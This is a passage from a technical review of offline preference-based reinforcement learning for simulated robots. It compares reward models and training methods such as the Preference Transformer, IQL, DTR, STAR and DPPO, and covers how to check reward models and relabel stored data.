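| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm (success rate) | 78.6% | 72.8% | 68.7% | 74.7% |

The LSTM results suggest that access to the past is not enough on its own. They don't show whether the importance weights or the transformer accounts for the difference in performance, because the LSTM has neither.

Most of the gap in walking and hopping comes from the hopping dataset mentioned earlier, where the scores are 12 and 85. The averages on the other three datasets are 79 and 83. The AntMaze gap is broader, but *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports a serious bug in that environment. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) reports that the bug affects how the maze sets its goals, and that once it is fixed, leading offline RL algorithms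 score below 12 even with the true reward.

Kim's group also compared the maze agents' behaviour by eye in 40 trials and preferred the Preference Transformer's agents to both alternatives. The researchers didn't know which agent was which, but they had also supplied the training labels, and they skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally.

Three other groups have since trained the Preference Transformer on Kim's human labels for the four walking and hopping datasets. One of them, Gao, Fang and colleagues, also retrained the Markovian model in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The averages differ widely, although all the groups used the same type of offline RL algorithm.

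| Who ran the experiment | Markovian model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* | – | 70.2 |
| Gao, Fang and colleagues | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | – | 87.1 |

In the only rerun of both models, the advantage shrinks from 21 points to 3. The Preference Transformer's average varies by 17 points between groups. Gao, Fang and colleagues found that choices such as how to rescale the learned rewards can change results significantly, which may explain much of this variation.

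Results with other labels are mixed. With the crowd labels that Yuan and colleagues collected, a plain network scored 73 and a similar transformer 69 on nine walking, hopping and running datasets. They tied at 56 in the mazes, and the transformer led by 54 to 49 on the robot hand. With two other offline RL algorithms, the transformer did better on the walking, hopping and running tasks. The larger model seems to do worse when labels are scarce. Gao, Shi and colleagues trained both models on 100 labels for each of eight robot-arm tasks, and the average success rate was 45% with the Markovian model and 34% with the Preference Transformer.

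The small network is therefore the sensible starting point. A transformer is worth trying when the judgement clearly depends on earlier events and there are several hundred human labels to train it on.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

People watching a clip also know how it ended, which affects how they judge the earlier decisions. Gao, Fang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can take a safe action, which leads to a neutral state, or a risky one, which leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time. The safe action is better on average, but the labelled data contains many lucky gambles. A win ranks above the safe choice in two pairs and above a loss in a third, and the safe choice ranks above a loss in a fourth.

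A Markovian model can fit all four labels while giving the gamble itself a higher reward than the safe action, because it shares the credit for a win between the decision and the outcome. In 500 training runs with different random seeds, the model predicted all the labels correctly every time but overvalued the gamble in almost half of the runs.

It is less clear whether this would mislead the final policy. Suppose one reward model gives 1 for gambling, 1 for the good state and −3 for the bad one, and another gives −1, 3 and −1. Both give 0 for safe steps. A win totals 2 and a loss −2 under either model, so both fit the labels, and the expected total for gambling is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.9 \times 2 = -1.6$. An RL algorithm that estimates values well will avoid the gamble with either reward, and Gao, Fang and colleagues accept that it may still find the best policy. The first model is riskier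 to use, though, because its immediate reward for gambling can lead the policy to gamble if the value estimates are poor or a heavy discount shrinks the later penalty.

Hindsight Preference Learning is a three-stage method that makes the reward for a step depend on the current state and action and on the next $k$ steps.

1. A *variational auto-encoder* learns from the whole unlabelled store to compress the next $k$ steps into a short vector $z$, from which it can reconstruct them. Alongside it, a network learns which vectors are likely to follow each state and action.
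2. The reward model $r(s,a,z)$ trains on the labelled pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Each $z$ comes from what actually happened next in the clip.
3. To relabel a transition, the program draws $N$ possible futures from the learned distribution and averages their rewards:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} r\bigl(s,a,z^{(l)}\bigr)$$

If gambling gets a reward of 1 when a win follows and −1 when a loss follows, its average is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. These probabilities come from the store, so it no longer matters that the labelled pairs contain too many wins. In the 500 runs, this method consistently gave the safe action the higher reward.

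A drawback of this averaging is that it uses the futures that followed under the behaviour policy. If the people who operated a robot arm often dropped objects after a good grasp, the grasp gets a low reward, even though the new policy might keep hold of the object.

On the four walking and hopping datasets, Hindsight Preference Learning averaged 90, compared with 78 for the Markovian model and 81 for the Preference Transformer. Much of the lead comes from one hopping dataset, where it scored 104 and they scored 86 and 79, respectively. The gap was widest on a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, where it scored 71 and they scored 14 and 11. That comparison is doubtful, because *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* reports 53 for the Preference Transformer on the same task with the same human labels. Hindsight Preference Learning was designed for cases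 where the labelled clips and the rest of the stored data come from different behaviour policies, and it beat the alternatives in most tests of this kind. Scores generally rose as the method looked further ahead, then fluctuated and dropped, probably because long futures are hard to compress.

### When labels are scarce

A single demonstration can help with credit assignment. Gao, Shi and colleagues compare every step of a labelled segment with the steps of an expert's run, and find the distance $d_t$ to the closest match. The weight of the step is then

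$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{-d_{t'}/\tau}}$$

and the weighted sum of rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour close matches. At the best setting they found, 0.7, a step at distance 0.2 gets about seven times the weight of a step at distance 1.6. Unlike the Preference Transformer's weights, these don't have to be learned from the labels.

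The table gives average success rates over the eight robot-arm tasks. LiRE is the ranked-list method described earlier. The method in the fourth row uses the demonstration more simply, by adding artificial pairs in which the expert is preferred to an ordinary segment.

| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian model | 45% | 42% |
| Preference Transformer | 34% | 39% |
| LiRE | 54% | 56% |
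| Markovian model with added expert pairs | 47% | 45% |
| Markovian model with demonstration weights | 62% | 69% |

The fourth row is the fairest comparison because the first three methods had no demonstration. With 200 human labels on two of the tasks, the demonstration weights led to success rates of 56% and 70%, compared with 19% and 39% for the Preference Transformer. On the plug task, the distribution of rewards was also much closer to the true one, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.48 instead of 4.46. That figure compares the distributions as a whole, so it doesn't measure whether the right steps got the high rewards.

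Steps that resemble expert behaviour get more weight, which is a problem when a clip loses because of a mistake. If the robot dropped the object, for example, that step may have decided the judgement, but it gets very little weight because it looks nothing like the demonstration.

A laboratory that already has a reward model for a similar task can adapt it instead of training a new one. *FLoRA* (2025) keeps the original model and restricts updates to a small number of parameters. This makes the network less likely to memorise the new labels or forget what it learned about situations they don't cover.

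### When labels are wrong

A wrong label distorts a Bradley–Terry reward most when the model had assigned a high probability to the correct label. *PEARL* (Liu, Du et al., 2024) addresses this by having the network output a mean and a variance for each reward, to represent uncertainty. The method needs this because it generates its labels automatically, by matching segments from a new task to labelled segments from an old one.

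SARA, a method by Rajaram and colleagues, puts all the winning segments in one group and all the losing segments in another, and discards the pairings. One transformer summarises each segment, and a second summarises sets of segments. Each training pass splits each group at random into two subsets. Training brings the summaries of the two winning subsets together, does the same for the losing subsets, and pushes winners and losers apart. The reward at any step is the similarity between the behaviour up to that point and the summary of all the winners. A wrongly labelled segment has little effect, because it shares few features with the rest of its group.

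Researchers flipped some of the human labels at random and trained policies on six datasets, four of walking and hopping and two of a kitchen robot. The "filtered" version of the Preference Transformer ignores up to 30% of the labels at each training step, specifically those it fits worst.

| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | Filtered version | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 75 | 78 |
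| 10% | 77 | 74 | 78 |
| 20% | 67 | 71 | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 71 |

With clean labels or 10% errors, SARA has almost no advantage. At 20% errors, its performance stays about the same while the Preference Transformer loses ten points. Filtering is much simpler to add and recovers some of the loss at 20% and 40%, but it slightly reduces performance when the labels are good. SARA cannot correct for a systematic bias, because the bias would affect the whole winning group and look like a shared feature.

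Policy scores are also an imprecise way to compare reward models on these datasets. On one hopping dataset with no flipped labels, the Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.09 with the true rewards, yet policies trained on them scored 90, compared with 81 for policies trained on the true rewards.

### Checks before relabelling

Reward models overfit easily. With Kim's settings of 10,000 training steps and 256 pairs per step, training on 500 labels uses each label about 5,000 times. Checking for overfitting before relabelling takes little time, since fitting the reward model takes minutes and training a policy takes hours.

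The first thing to measure is accuracy on labels that the model hasn't seen. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses 2,000 training pairs and 100 separate test pairs for each of three robot-arm tasks, plus 100 test pairs from a fourth task that the model never trained on. It is best to take test pairs from trajectories kept entirely out of the training set, because overlapping clips from one run are nearly the same example. With 100 test pairs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%, so a small difference between models is weak evidence that one is better.

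Label errors limit the accuracy a reward model can reach on the test labels. If annotators make random mistakes 10% of the time, a perfect reward model matches 90% of those labels. A model that fits 100% of its training labels has memorised the mistakes. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence, so the loss on the test pairs is worth tracking too. If the loss rises while accuracy stays level, the model is assigning more confidence to its wrong answers, and training should stop earlier.

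High accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. Every run of the gambling experiment had perfect accuracy on its labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a paper on language models, warns that accuracy can mislead when the test pairs differ from what the trained policy produces. The same applies here, because random pairs from a store of mostly clumsy behaviour barely test the model's ability to rank good behaviour. A few test pairs should therefore come from the best recordings.

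A second check uses an ensemble, like those used to choose queries. It trains about five reward models, subtracts each model's average reward from its outputs, and measures how much the results vary across models on each stored transition. This would have exposed the problem with the gamble, where models trained from different seeds were split almost evenly on which action they rated better. The check can't reveal an error that all the models share, such as one caused by a consistent bias in the labels.

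Training many large networks takes a lot of computation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a way to measure the spread with less. The method first trains one network briefly and records how its parameters move, then restricts further learning to the few directions in which they moved most. With so few dimensions, the extended Kalman filter, a classical algorithm, can track a probability distribution over the parameters and update it after each label. Drawing samples from the distribution gives as many reward models as needed. The method predicted preferences at least as well as ensembles and other alternatives, and its confidence estimates were at least as reliable. The final policies were only competitive with those from the other methods, which is another sign that better label prediction doesn't guarantee a better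 policy.

The third check is to plot the reward along a few recordings of known quality. In Kim's maze examples, the curve rises as the robot approaches the goal and drops when it flips over, and the importance weights spike at the turn towards the goal and at the flip. A curve that barely moves through a success shows the credit-assignment problem described above. Failures are a more revealing test than successes. *Position* (2026), which argues that reward models for robots need data on bad behaviour, tested three existing models against human rankings. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly in simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% in tool use, where guessing would get 50%.

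The bad recordings should include failures that look harmless. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* reports an experiment in which policies trained on the Preference Transformer's rewards, learned from 200 labels, made the hopping robot stand still. Plotting the reward along a recording of a motionless robot might have revealed the problem.

The same paper suggests another test, which needs no labels. The model compares a segment with a version of it shifted by a few steps. No person could tell the two apart, so the predicted preference should be close to 50%, but without a correction the researchers' own preference model often gave predictions far from that. They added a penalty of $(\hat P - 0.5)^2$ for such pairs, where $\hat P$ is the predicted preference. The penalty also improved the policies they trained with ordinary reward models.

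## Relabelling the store and training the policy

Once a reward model passes these checks, it scores every transition in the store, and an offline RL algorithm trains a policy on the scored transitions. Most problems at this stage come from choices that the preference labels don't determine, such as where to set zero on the reward scale.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run each reward model in the ensemble over every stored transition.
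2. Put the models' outputs on a common scale and average them.
3. Set the zero point and the scale of the averaged reward.
4. Mark the transitions that really ended an episode.
5. Choose how much of each training batch comes from which recordings.
6. Train a policy with offline RL.
7. Save a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals.

### Labelling the transitions

Relabelling is simple with a Markovian reward model, which scores each transition separately, but harder with a transformer. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Preference Transformer on 200-step clips and then had to label runs of up to 1,000 steps. Transformers perform poorly on inputs longer than those they were trained on, but cutting the runs into 200-step pieces distorts the rewards. In one 712-step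 hopping run, the reward rose and fell with a period of 200 steps and barely responded to the robot's jumps and landings. Kim's group avoided these cuts by giving the network a sliding window that ends at the step being labelled.

Averaging the ensemble can also go wrong, because the labels don't fix a model's zero point and fix its spread only loosely, so both can differ between models. If one model's rewards run from 0 to 0.2 and another's from −3 to 3, the second almost entirely determines their plain average. Tu and colleagues therefore normalise the output of each of their three models before averaging. On nine walking, hopping and running datasets with crowd labels, this raised the average score of implicit Q-learning (explained below) from 73.3 to 74.2, and that of TD3+BC, an algorithm that mixes value learning with imitation, from 51.9 to 64.1.

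However, normalising the true reward made their own method noticeably worse, and they suspect it spoiled the value estimates. If the normalisation also moved the zero point, that could be part of the reason, because the hopping and walking episodes end when the robot falls.

### Why the zero point matters

A constant offset in the reward does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but a policy can often influence how long an episode lasts. An offset of 0.1 per step adds 5 to the total reward of a 50-step episode and 20 to that of a 200-step episode.

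Adding a constant offset to the learned reward at every step does not change how well it fits the labels, but it can change which behaviour earns the most. For example, suppose an episode ends when a robot arm places a block. Placing it in 50 steps earns a total of 12, and hovering beside the target for 200 steps earns 4. With an offset of +0.1, placing earns 17 and hovering earns 24, so the best policy never places the block. A negative offset causes the opposite problem in tasks where failure ends the episode. If a robot earns 10 by hopping for 200 steps and 2 by falling over after 50, an offset of −0.1 changes the totals to −10 and −3, so falling becomes the better choice.

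Discounting shrinks the effect without removing it. An offset $c$ changes the return of an episode with $T$ steps by

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the offset adds 4.0 to the discounted return of a 50-step episode and 8.7 to that of a 200-step episode. If every episode has the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so the offset is harmless.

Christiano's group set the average reward to zero, which picks a constant but doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on what the store contains. If the store is full of failed attempts, hovering near the goal is far better than average, so it gets a positive reward and the agent has an incentive to keep hovering.

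A better way is to decide what an ending means. If episodes end only in success, the laboratory can shift the rewards so that the highest is zero, and then delay never pays. If they end only in failure, it can make the lowest reward zero, and then survival never costs anything. When both kinds of ending occur, neither shift is safe. The alternative is to treat the final state as lasting forever. If the reward model gives the finished state $r_{\text{end}}$ per step, the last transition gets the target value

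$$r + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}$$

For $r_{\text{end}} = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is 89. Every episode is now effectively infinite, so a constant offset in the reward no longer changes which policy is best. But this method relies heavily on the reward model's score for a single state, so the labelled clips need to include many endings.

### Real endings and the choice of data

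Recordings also stop for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a time limit. The training target has to distinguish the two cases:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and $d$ is 1 if the episode really ended and 0 otherwise. Simulated hopping runs stop after 1,000 steps even if the robot is hopping well. If each step earns a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot's last state has a value of about 100. Setting $d = 1$ there would train the value function to give it a value of 1. When runs are stored end to end in one file, a program can also make the opposite mistake and treat the first state of one run as the continuation of the previous run.

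The unlabelled recordings are usually worth including in the training data. When Tu's group trained only on the trajectories in the preference dataset, their method's average score fell from 82.9 to 73.4, and its score on one hopping dataset fell from 92.5 to 49.0. Each of those stores holds recordings of a single kind of robot doing roughly one thing. For a store that covers many tasks, DeepMind's mixture of 75% general and 25% task-specific data is a reasonable starting point.

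### Implicit Q-learning

The most common training algorithm in offline preference-based RL is *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). IQL uses three losses and, unlike ordinary Q-learning, estimates how good the best *recorded* actions are without evaluating its value network on any others.

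The first trains a state value $V(s)$. For a recorded state and action, let $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The *expectile loss* is

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{store}}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\right|\,u^2\,\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when the action is worth less than $V$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, errors in both directions are weighted equally and $V$ becomes the average value of the recorded actions. With $\tau = 0.7$, a common setting, errors are weighted 0.7 for actions better than $V$ and 0.3 for worse ones, which pushes $V$ above the average. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action.

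Suppose the store contains three actions for one state, worth 2, 4 and 9. Their average is 5. The loss puts $V$ at 6.2 with $\tau = 0.7$, at 7.9 with 0.9 and at 8.9 with 0.99. If the network would extrapolate a value of 20 for some fourth action, it makes no difference, because the loss never includes that action. (With real robot data the exact same state almost never recurs, so the comparison is really between actions in similar states, and it depends on how the network generalises.)

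The second loss trains $Q$ on each stored transition:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

This target needs the next state but no next action. $V$ gives more weight to good actions, while the squared error in $L_Q$ trains the other network to average over what happened after each action. If a single network did both, it would also give more weight to lucky outcomes, and a reckless action that once turned out well would look like a good choice.

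The third loss produces the policy by weighted imitation:

$$L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The policy learns to copy recorded actions, giving much more weight to those whose estimated value exceeds $V$. IQL avoids evaluating unrecorded actions during training, but the trained policy can still take them. For example, if half the recordings steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a simple policy network may average the two and steer straight at it.

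### Scale and checkpoints

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change what IQL learns, because the last loss multiplies the advantage $Q - V$ by a fixed $\beta$. Yang and colleagues use $\beta = 3$. In the example with $\tau = 0.7$, the best action has an advantage of 2.8 and so a weight of about 4,000, while the other two have weights near zero. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, the weights would be 0.28, 0.51 and 2.3, and the two worse actions would get 26% of the total imitation weight.

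The published IQL code rescales rewards in two ways. For the walking and hopping tasks, it divides each reward by the difference between the highest and lowest trajectory returns in the dataset and multiplies by 1,000. It also caps the imitation weights at 100. For the ant mazes, where the benchmark's reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, it subtracts 1 from every reward, so each step before the goal gets -1. The first method is less reliable with learned rewards. If the best trajectory has 1,000 steps and the worst has 100, an accidental offset of 0.1 per step widens the range of returns by 90. It is therefore better to fix the zero point before the scale.

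Checkpoints are useful because performance can drift during training. Tu's group scored 82.9 on average with the last checkpoint and 85.1 with the best one, but they needed rollouts to know which was best. A laboratory that can't run rollouts should choose a stopping point in advance. It can still reject some checkpoints by looking at their value estimates. If no reward exceeds 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no state can have a value above 100, so an estimate of 150 means training has gone wrong.

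### How reward errors and value errors compound

IQL limits inflated values for unrecorded actions, but it doesn't correct inflated rewards for recorded ones. When $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that is 0.05 too high at every step of a long stretch can raise the value of its first state by as much as 5. Random errors also inflate values, because training selects the routes on which they happen to be positive. If ten routes are equally good and their learned returns have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the route with the highest learned return will be overvalued by about 3 on average.

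Tu and colleagues show how an error in the reward model can produce a route that nobody recorded. In their example, the store contains the routes 1–3–5, 1–4–6, 2–4–5 and 2–4–6 through six states. The reward model gives the move from 4 to 5 a reward of 3 instead of its true value of 2, which makes 1–4–5 look better than 1–3–5, the best route from state 1. A value-based algorithm then joins the move from 1 to 4 in one recording to the move from 4 to 5 in another. The preference labels can't reveal the error, because 2–4–5 already wins all its comparisons and overrating one of its moves only increases its predicted lead.

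This is reward over-optimisation on fixed data, the offline counterpart of the delusions that DeepMind's team repaired with new robot episodes. But joining recordings is also the main attraction of offline RL, and without it Shin and colleagues could not have taught their point robot to circle. The remedies below are all meant to make joining more cautious. A more principled approach is to plan for the least favourable reward that fits the labels. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves guarantees for this kind of learning when the data covers a good policy, but Tu's group points out that the set of plausible rewards is hard to construct for neural networks.

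### A lower discount where values are uncertain

OPRIDE chooses its queries by disagreement about values, and it uses the same disagreement when it trains the final policy. In each batch, it lowers the discount from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of transitions on which its value functions differ most. A next state worth 50 then contributes 35 to the target instead of 49.5. Compared with the usual discount, one such transition on a route reduces the value of what follows by 29%, and two reduce it by half.

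With ten random queries on each of seven robot-arm tasks, this rule raised the average score from 46 to 58. Lowering uncertain rewards instead raised it only to 47. (The paper also compares the two penalties in a separate table with a much larger gap, but there the discount has the benefit of OPRIDE's better queries.)

OPRIDE's performance looks sensitive to its settings, although Yang's group describes the results as robust. On four tasks, it averaged 85 with a discount of 0.7, but 78 with 0.6 and 77 with 0.8. Changing the share of transitions from 30% to 20% or 40% lowered the average to 77 or 79, respectively. A laboratory that cannot run rollouts would have no way to find the best settings for a new task.

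The rule's effect also depends on where zero reward is set. A lower discount factor shrinks positive values, but it moves negative values up toward zero. A value of −50, for example, counts as −35 instead of −49.5, which makes doubtful routes look better. The rule therefore doesn't combine well with shifting the highest reward to zero, since that shift leaves no positive values.

### Staying close to whole trajectories

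In-dataset trajectory return regularisation (DTR), the method from Tu's group, starts with a *Decision Transformer*. This network learns to imitate recorded actions given the recent states and the *return-to-go*, which is the total learned reward in the rest of the same recording. A user can then request a high return and get the kind of action that preceded high returns. In the six-state example, only two recordings pass through state 1. The one with the higher return goes to state 3, so the network does too. It never takes the path 1–4–5, because no single recording has that path's return.

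Imitation alone would give up most of the benefit of joining recordings, so DTR also trains a value function and combines the two in the policy's loss:

$$L_\pi = L_{\text{DT}} - \lambda \sum_i Q(s_i, \hat a_i)$$

$L_{\text{DT}}$ is the imitation error and $\hat a_i$ is the action the policy proposes. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows steadily, so the policy first learns to follow good recordings and later departs from them. At run time, the user requests five returns between half and twice the best return in the store, and the system takes the proposed action with the highest $Q$.

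The table gives average scores with crowd labels. The third row uses a constant $\lambda$ and no ensemble normalisation.

| Trainer | Walking, hopping and running (9 datasets) | Robot hand (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Decision Transformer alone | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Transformer with value function | 78.3 | 41.1 |
| DTR | 82.9 | 49.1 |

On the first group of tasks, about half of DTR's lead over IQL comes from combining imitation with values, and the rest comes from the growing weight and the normalisation. The combination is a sensible answer to the joining problem, but the researchers set the maximum weight separately for different tasks and datasets, from 0.001 for one door-opening store to 3 for one hopping store. They say this maximum needs tuning for the best performance, and there is no obvious way to tune it with only a fixed store. Training also takes about twice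 as long as with IQL.

### Limiting the gap between winners and losers

Some inflated rewards come from overconfidence. Because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps rewarding a wider gap between winner and loser, a network that can fit all its labels keeps stretching its rewards for as long as training continues. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), stop this by training on softened labels, with $1-\varepsilon$ in place of 1 and $\varepsilon$ in place of 0. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the summed rewards is

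$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The target gap is 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the gap between the two sums exceeds the target, training narrows it, whereas Christiano's allowance for random answers still favours an ever wider gap when the label is right. One drawback of softened labels is that slight and strong preferences get the same target. If A beats B and B beats C, all three pairs can't have a gap of 4.6, so the network can only approximate the targets.

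STAR also learns a cautious value function that, like IQL's, uses only recorded actions. It replaces the expectile with a soft maximum, which moves from the average to the highest value as its temperature falls. A penalty then keeps the policy close to the actions to which this function gives high values.

With Kim's human labels, STAR averaged 58.7 in the ant mazes and 91.5 on walking and hopping, compared with 55.9 and 88.7 for DTR. This improvement of about 4% is much smaller than the 29.7% improvement over earlier methods reported for offline tasks in the paper's abstract. On four robot-arm datasets, STAR succeeded 77.0% of the time and DTR 74.3%, but a method without a separate reward model reached 79.3%.

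Tests that removed parts of STAR gave more striking results, but the agents in them were still gathering experience. In a window-opening task, success fell from 65% to 50% without softened labels, to 41% without the policy penalty and to 10% without either. Bai and colleagues also found that larger values of $\varepsilon$ suited tasks with few labels, where overfitting is worse. Softened labels take one line of code, so they are worth trying offline even without a direct test in that setting.

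### Restricting the actions before training

A penalty can fail if the learned reward is tempting enough, whereas a hard limit can't. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, first train a network $\pi_b$ to imitate the recordings. The new policy may then only adjust the imitated action, by at most $r$ in each dimension:

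$$a = \pi_b(s) + a', \qquad a' \in [-r, r]^N$$

With $r = 0.2$, if the imitator sets a motor to 0.5, the policy can choose any value from 0.3 to 0.7. The smaller search space also makes the RL problem easier.

The table gives average scores on nine walking, hopping and running datasets, with a scripted teacher and a million labelled pairs per dataset. The methods in rows two to five all use the same learned reward.

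| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.8 |
| RL without restriction | 57.9 |
| RL with a penalty for leaving the data | 58.9 |
| IQL on the relabelled store | 65.3 |
| RL with restricted actions | 74.4 |
| IQL with the true reward | 81.2 |

The unrestricted and penalised policies sometimes over-optimised the learned reward, scoring higher on it while scoring lower on the true reward. When actions were restricted, the two scores moved together in the examples that Xu and colleagues plot.

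The method isn't fully offline. Its second step trains the policy with standard online algorithms, which need rollouts in the simulator, so the comparison with IQL is uneven. The scores are also those of the best policy seen during training. A laboratory with only a store would have to replace the simulator with a learned transition model, whose errors the policy could exploit. The box around the imitator's action can also exclude good actions when the recordings contain two good ways of doing something. If half of them steer left and half right, the imitator may steer straight ahead, and a small box around that action contains neither of the good ones.

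### Common symptoms and what to try

Mistakes in the reward's zero point or the episode endings can ruin a policy even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly, so these are the first things to check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hovers near the goal and never finishes | Rewards near the goal are positive and finishing forfeits them | Shift the highest reward to zero, or treat the final state as lasting forever |
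| The agent falls or gives up early | Most rewards are negative and the episode's end stops them | Shift the lowest reward to zero, or treat the final state as lasting forever |
| Values collapse near the end of long, successful recordings | The data marks time limits as real endings | Set $d = 0$ at time limits |
| The learned reward repeats at a fixed interval | A transformer labelled the recordings in separate blocks | Use a sliding window |
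| The policy copies good and bad recordings alike | Rewards are nearly flat, or too small for $\beta$ | Inspect the reward curves, then rescale the rewards or raise $\beta$ |
| A handful of transitions dominate the imitation loss | Rewards are too large for $\beta$ | Rescale the rewards, lower $\beta$ or cap the weights |
| Values exceed the highest reward divided by $1-\gamma$ | The value network extrapolates to unrecorded actions | Use IQL or another pessimistic trainer |
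| Reward gaps keep growing while the loss on test labels rises | The reward model is overconfident | Soften the labels or stop training earlier |
| The policy promises a high learned return but behaves badly in a trial | It joins recordings through overrated steps | Label segments around those steps, lower the discount where values disagree, or stay closer to whole trajectories |

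## Training a policy from preferences without a reward model

Many of these faults arise when the RL algorithm uses the reward model. Some researchers avoid this step by training the policy directly on the preference labels.

The main argument for training without a reward model is that fewer parts introduce fewer errors. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, count up to four separately trained networks in the usual procedure: a reward model, two critics and a policy. Each needs tuning, and errors in one carry over to the next. Removing the reward model also prevents the policy from exploiting steps that the model overrates. Kang and colleagues add that a single reward per step can't capture everything in a judgement about a whole trajectory, particularly when the order of events matters.

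Training without a reward model has two drawbacks. First, most direct methods give a laboratory nothing like a learned reward, which it could plot along a few recordings before training a policy for hours. Second, the unlabelled recordings are harder to use. A reward model can score the whole store, but a loss computed on labelled clips covers only those clips. For example, 500 pairs of 100-step clips contain at most 100,000 steps, a tenth of a million-step store. The methods below differ mainly in how they use the other nine tenths.

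### Finding the preferred point among trajectories

Kang's method, offline preference-guided policy optimisation (OPPO), first learns to imitate every stored trajectory, which requires no labels. An encoder compresses each trajectory into a short vector $z$, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ learns to reproduce the trajectory from its vector. The policy can then imitate a poor trajectory or an excellent one, depending on which vector it receives.

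The preference labels then locate the vector $z^*$ for the behaviour that people like best. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected trajectories, the loss is

$$L = \max\{0,\; \lVert z^* - z^+\rVert - \lVert z^* - z^-\rVert + m\}$$

With a margin $m$ of 1, if $z^*$ is 2.0 from the preferred trajectory and 2.5 from the other, the loss is 0.5, so training moves $z^*$ towards the preferred trajectory and away from the other. Training also uses the labels to adjust the encoder, which helps group good trajectories together. At run time, the policy receives $z^*$.

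With scripted labels on nine walking, hopping and running datasets, the policy averaged 80 with $z^*$ and 65 with the vector of the best recorded trajectory, so the search did better than copying the best run. The search also means that users don't have to choose what return to request, as they do with the Decision Transformer.

Those results used 50,000 labels per dataset. With 500, the average score on three hopping datasets fell from 94 to 84, and the score on the dataset of mixed quality fell from 89 to 69. Kang and colleagues call the average drop robust performance. With 500 human labels from Kim's group, the score on the mixed-quality dataset was 93. It isn't clear why people's labels should be so much better than the script's.

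### Staying close to the preferred clips

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* presents a method called DPPO, which judges a policy by whether it would have acted like the winners. At each state in a clip, DPPO measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded one. The average over the clip's $k$ steps is the distance between the policy and the clip:

$$d(\pi, \sigma) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\bigl[\lVert \tilde a - a_t \rVert\bigr]$$

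Training then maximises a score that is high when the policy is closer to the preferred clip $\sigma^+$ than to the rejected clip $\sigma^-$:

$$S = \log \frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)} + e^{-\lambda\, d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}$$

The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, keeps the policy near the data. Suppose the policy is at distance 0.5 from the winning clip and 1.0 from the losing clip. With $\lambda = 1$, the score is −0.47, and it stays there if the policy drifts to distances of 2.5 and 3.0, where it resembles neither clip. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the same drift lowers the score from −0.69 to −1.31. Penalizing this drift is a form of pessimism, although the method has no value function.

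DPPO trains a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, then uses its predictions to label random pairs of clips from the unlabelled store. The method therefore still has two stages and relies on a learned predictor. This predictor is harder to exploit than a reward model because it only compares recorded clips, so the policy can't search for behaviour that it overrates. DPPO rounds each prediction to a definite answer, so a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one.

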